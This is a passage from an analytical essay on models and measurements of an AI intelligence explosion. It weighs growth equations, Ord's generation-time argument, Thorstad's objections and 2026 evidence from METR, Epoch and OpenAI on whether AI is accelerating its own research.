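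Luuk's simulations are more informative about how kinds of work differ. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as they might be on a computer. When ten of the steps in the digital case required permission from someone outside, the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary researcher fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. So permissions and slow experiments can restrain even a very intelligent agent, but experiments are less of a limit when the work is digital. Much of AI research is digital, so the limits that Amodei and Luuk describe may delay the cures and the weapons more than they delay the intelligence explosion.

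### Do abilities rise together?

Even if an ability to design AI did explode, other abilities might not follow, which is Chalmers' correlation obstacle. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offered a way to check whether they do. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, adapted tests for each, and scored each ability out of 10. Two of OpenAI's models scored as follows.

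| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven abilities improved and three did not change. GPT-5's mathematics score reached the maximum while its score for storing new memories stayed at zero, so a person with the same profile would be a fine mathematician who forgot every conversation. The total score hides this weakness. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, which sounds nearly complete, but it could not learn from what it did the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compared a mind to an engine whose weakest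 part limits its power.

The ten categories come from the study of people, and their equal weights are a convention, like the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. Two models from one company are also too few to establish how abilities correlate. But unlike a single score, the profile lets readers look up the abilities they care about.

By the end of 2026, AI had become much more capable in the areas where it was strongest. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann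 Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

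Four days after the first release, a group of Google researchers published a test of the opposite kind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from ones that some AI model had already got wrong. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted an answer as right only if the model also got it right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question, the average for those five fell to 86%, which means failing about 76 questions instead of about 16. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with those than with text.

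The exam's design exaggerates the striking contrast with the Riemann hypothesis, since anyone would look uneven on a test built from the mistakes of people like them. The single-try scores also show that the best models have closed most of these gaps. The remaining problem is largely inconsistency, which Kelly and colleagues argue ordinary tests miss because they measure a model's best performance rather than its worst.

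Inconsistency matters most in long pieces of work. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 22% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 95% of the time. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can reject a faulty step and the system can try again. Few other fields have such a strict check, which may be part of why these systems perform best in mathematics.

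Such uneven abilities are strong evidence against treating machine intelligence as a single quantity. They also make it unsafe to infer one benefit or danger on the old lists from another. A machine that proves famous theorems may not be able to run a hospital, so that ability has to be tested separately.

These weaknesses count much less against an explosion. Chalmers' restated argument requires one ability that amplifies itself, and a machine may be good at designing AI even if it often misreads pictures. It might set off an explosion long before it met Bostrom's definition, which requires it to surpass us in virtually everything. Some gaps would hold it back, however. If machines did 90% of the work of AI research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast. The weaknesses that matter for an explosion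 are therefore those in AI research, and GPT-6's failures at debugging, which Chan and colleagues reported, are better evidence about whether one will happen than misread pictures are.

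## Models and measurements of the feedback loop, 2008 to 2026

If an explosion depends on ability at AI research, we can ask how much sooner each improvement in AI systems brings the next one, which is a more definite question than what intelligence is. Since 2008, the discussion has increasingly focused on this. The answers use measurable quantities such as economic output, computing costs and test scores. Hardly any of these measure intelligence in Good's sense, which covers every intellectual activity.

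### Growth eras and a nuclear pile

In *Economics of the Singularity*, published in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, Hanson divided the world's economic history into eras of fairly steady growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Farming therefore sped up growth nearly 280 times, and industry about 60 times. Another speed-up of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought intelligent machines could cause it, because factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise children.

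Two transitions are a very small sample, and the figure for hunters depends on guesses about prehistoric populations. Hanson's measure also has little to do with intelligence, because an economy full of copied minds of ordinary ability could double every month without any ultraintelligent machines.

Later in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a company whose tools help it make better tools, and noted that the engineer Douglas Engelbart had tried this. Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s, wanted his inventions to help his own team invent more, but they did not make the team rich or powerful. Hanson thought that any one group produces only a small part of the knowledge it needs, so it gains more by trading than by improving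 itself alone. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed the inventors' brains, so the most important part of the loop never improved. He argued that an AI that could redesign itself would not have this limitation.

Yudkowsky compared such an AI to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, it would have died out. The comparison shows how much can depend on a small difference in the strength of a feedback loop. But neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a quantity they could measure the way Fermi could count neutrons.

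### Returns on thinking

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable* (2011), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel proposed that machines producing new ideas a hundred to a thousand times as fast as people do would be enough to count as an intelligence explosion. At a hundred times the human rate, a century of research would take a year. Like Good's 1962 note, this criterion uses the speed of discovery and needs no scale of intelligence, so an explosion in speed alone could qualify. They also thought the loop could start only with a machine that understands AI as well as its designers do, because an artificial person of average ability could no more redesign itself than most people could.

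In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky described self-improvement as a kind of investment. A mind can use its thinking to become better at thinking, then use the improved thinking in the same way. As Field and colleagues summarise his definition, an explosion occurs when such investments accelerate their own returns. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years, and because brains use a lot of energy, each increase must have brought a benefit that outweighed the extra energy used. He concluded that the returns had not been falling steeply. This is reasonable evidence about how bigger brains helped survival, but much weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because nobody was using a bigger brain to design a still bigger one.

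Bostrom put the same idea into a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast. Bostrom expected effort to grow sharply after the point he called the crossover, when most of the system's improvement comes from its own work.

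The ratio separates how much effort there will be from how hard the work will get, two questions that earlier writers had combined. But no one can measure recalcitrance directly. People infer it from how fast a system improves for a given effort, so the ratio can fit any history of progress. It predicts nothing until someone finds another way to estimate one of its terms.

### The growth equation

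Economists had an equation that could take estimates of this kind. Let A stand for an AI system's ability, and suppose that

rate of change of A = k × A^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly progress feeds on itself. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the three possible regimes look like this:

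| r | Years for each of the first four doublings | Years for ten doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 75 | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | exponential |
| 2 | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ | just under 2 | infinite after 2 years |

Bostrom's ratio fits into this equation. If the system supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. If recalcitrance instead halves whenever intelligence doubles, r is 2.

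To estimate r, recent modellers start from a theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It holds that the rate at which researchers improve a technology is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of the technology. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1 when β is above 0, so growth slows.

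Ord explains how the result changes if the researchers are AI systems, whose number is not fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do. Doubling A then doubles the number of artificial researchers that the same computers can run, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and there is a finite-time singularity. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and progress slows down. Solomonoff and Moravec had built the same feedback into their speed models, with faster chips in place of better software.

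Ord adds that such a model describes what he calls a labour explosion, a growth in the supply of work, rather than an intelligence explosion. A billion artificial researchers, none better than a good human one, would satisfy the equations but not Good's definition. Ord regards this as a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but he notes that there is still no model of that process.

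### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025, is the fullest case that growth of this kind will not happen. He starts from the burden of proof. The claim that machines will improve faster and faster until they are far beyond us is extraordinary, and he finds the arguments for it too thin to support it. He then gives reasons to expect progress to slow down:

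- Good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.
- A process with many parts can go only as fast as the parts that do not improve.
- Chips, energy and money are limited, and so is the amount of circuitry that physics allows on a chip.
- Exponential growth in computing has tended to bring only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

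The 18-fold increase in researchers supports the case for an explosion when compared with the growth in chip density. Transistor density doubled about 21 times over the same period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. If chips had been doing the research, each doubling of the workforce would have led to about five more. Ideas did get harder to find, but far too slowly to cancel the gain. Defenders of the explosion, such as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, therefore accept Thorstad's premise that ideas get harder to find but dispute the size of the effect. Chip density is not the same as research ability, so the estimates that matter are those for AI software.

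Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A value above 1 leads to acceleration if AI does the research. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, all with wide margins of error. Thorstad is therefore right that nobody has established the growth the argument needs, but the evidence does not rule it out.

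His point about unimproved parts is harder to answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If artificial researchers need experiments as much as people do, a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but the results so far are inconclusive.

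His argument from steady gains is weaker for chess than for weather forecasts, because the steadiness in chess partly reflects the logarithmic Elo scale, while we can measure forecast errors in degrees.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but AI systems arrive in steps, and Ord shows that this makes a finite-time singularity much harder to reach. He calls the length of one round of the loop the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear reactions.

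If each system's ability is the square of the last one's (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536) and each round takes six months, the figure has 309 digits after five years, but it remains finite on every later date. If each system instead adds only one point, but each round takes half as long as the one before, starting at six months, then infinitely many rounds fit into a year and ability becomes infinite at the end of it.

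Ord proves that for a singularity to occur in finite time, the generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit. As with Moravec's generations of machines, times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, however large the gains. If the times are 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a point and so on are enough.

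Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink toward zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions around itself in seconds, but this alone soon stops helping. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore expects progress to speed up as machines take over from people, settle into a very fast exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally level off.

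Ord also shows that we cannot tell from any stretch of data, however long, whether AI is heading for a singularity without making assumptions about what happens later. For example, some measure of AI could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern forever without a singularity, although many people would conclude that one was coming. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which have the advantage of being measurable in days.

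Fast progress could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, we would get a decade of progress every year.

Ord also warns about a popular measure of AI, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, takes a set of mostly software tasks, finds out how long skilled people need for each, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizon could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on such tasks. The model might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea, so an infinite time horizon would not be enough to meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

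### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and computing stopped growing, and call such acceleration self-sustaining. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much stricter definition than that of Chan and colleagues, who use the term for years of progress compressed into months.

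They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. One point is roughly the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The calculation goes round the loop in three steps:

1. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index.
2. Each point raises the productivity of AI research by some percentage, which is the unknown.
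3. Doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of the software, judging by recent years, when both roughly tripled annually.

The loop sustains itself if the 4.5 points gained from each doubling of efficiency at least double research productivity, which requires each point to add about 15%. To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They used an estimate by Anthropic's staff that productivity had risen fourfold since early 2025. Over 16 points, this comes to 9% a point, so each doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by only about half.

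Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very probably too high, so the true figure may well be lower. If productivity had only doubled, each point would have added a little over 4%. But they think the figure is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

The calculation avoids the problem of scale that troubled Chalmers. If Epoch AI had given each model twice as many points, doubling efficiency would add nine points, each point would need to contribute about half as much, and the conclusion would be the same. The index is only an intermediate step between one gain in efficiency and the next, so any numbering that keeps the models in order will do. Only efficiency and research productivity need a proper scale. We can measure efficiency by the amount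 of computing a task takes. Research productivity is harder to measure, but still easier than intelligence.

The index covers many more skills than the feedback loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, because AI improves most easily at tasks with answers that a computer can check. Mathematical breakthroughs might then come one after another while hospitals and courts changed little. This is Chalmers' correlation obstacle in economic terms. Such an explosion would not directly produce Good's machine, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that made its successors much more versatile.

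Even the narrow loop might run only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two jobs that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to just over $50 million, which roughly doubles efficiency, but AI can then reduce the total very little until it learns to improve the other job. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and people in the middle of one could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

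### Many researchers or better ones

Most of these models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore splits progress into *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks for a given amount of computing.

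In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit the pace. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, so a company with enough computing for a thousand artificial researchers still has only a thousand, even though they can do more kinds of work.

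Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that tasks become rarer at a regular rate as they get longer. On the data he uses, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do, so three doublings would leave them with about 6% of the work they started with. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, though he attributes less than half of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing.

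Both kinds of progress must score above 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. He ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both scores exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. He stresses that this is not a 49% chance of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from the past. Almost half the uncertainty comes from one number, the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Published estimates of that rate differ more than tenfold.

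If efficiency is that close to the threshold, lowering its score by about 6% would prevent the explosion in the model, however fast capability rose. But the model leaves out the computing that experiments need, which could slow progress, and research judgement better than any person's, which could speed it up. Tadepalli's "capability" also stops at 100%, when AI can do everything that human researchers do. An AI that does a task better than any person counts only as more efficient at it, so the model would treat Good's ultraintelligent machine much like one that did human-level work more efficiently.

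### Acceleration inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most direct evidence so far came from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration.

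Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. People still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw nothing that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

Staff thought the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, since the staff had put little effort into answering informal polls, and a company does not speed up twelvefold just because its employees do. Counts of merged code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's developers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argued that if the code was as good as before, this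 implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagreed, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

METR's own figure is better evidence than either, but outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic removed much of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details could show others how to go faster.

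Unlike the 15% threshold, the figure of 1.9 depends on the scale, because it compares the points gained in two periods and counts a point near the top of the index the same as one lower down. The result also depends on the choice of tests. When Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, it found one on three measures but not on a fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. METR warned that Anthropic's index might exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check.

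METR's finding shows that the loop exists and is already strong enough to notice, but a doubled pace does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' test concerns what would happen if computing and staff stopped growing, and at Anthropic both were still growing.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes measuring models by how well they predict unseen text before any training for special purposes, rather than by tests of particular skills. The *loss* is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the fragment of text that comes next. For OpenAI's models, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct fragment rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki associates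 these seemingly small steps with fluent conversation, useful step-by-step reasoning, and major advances in mathematics and hacking.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI said the loss began to fall much faster in 2026. But the company credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Its statement is therefore better evidence that progress accelerated than that AI caused the acceleration.

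The loss is a poor substitute for intelligence in Good's sense. People are bad at guessing the next fragment of text, and language models surpassed them at it long before the models could do much else well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although almost three years separated them. Nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training, which the loss does not measure. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

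### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that measurements like these mislead people about how AI performs in real work. He compares forecasts based on METR's time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied, and the gap was widening. Naam thinks this is because tests need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

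A March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes* also supports this. The people in charge of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard automated test used as a stand-in for useful work.

Naam's objection applies directly to Tadepalli's estimate of capability, which uses the time horizon. But at 3.45, that estimate would still pass if the horizon for real research grew at only a third of the measured rate. The objection is more damaging to forecasts that extend the horizon to tasks lasting years and give a date for superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic, where the question was how much faster the models were improving, are also less vulnerable than those forecasts, though they too depend on tasks that are easy to check.

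### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to their 2025 interviews, which predate most of these measurements, and 25 took part. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. A shortage of computing power came up in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in five.

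Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said that academics had not seen the progress from inside, and sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors. The sample was not random, and people who find the subject important were probably more willing to talk about it, so the numbers are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The participants' reasons are more useful. Fifteen participants separated carrying out research from choosing what to research, and many of them expected the choosing to be harder for AI. Neither the code counts nor the time horizon measures the ability to choose what to research well.

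Forecasters were cautious in a METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The typical expert gave a 20% chance that a broad measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave it 8%. By May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

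Field and colleagues gave their participants a definition of "intelligence explosion", which most earlier surveys of opinion on the subject would have benefited from doing. By this definition, AI builds better AI, faster each time, until the process needs no people and capabilities grow exponentially. But in exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If each round brings the same proportional gain in less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Two participants could therefore agree that an explosion was likely while one expected exponential growth and the other expected faster-than-exponential growth (the middle and bottom rows of the growth table).
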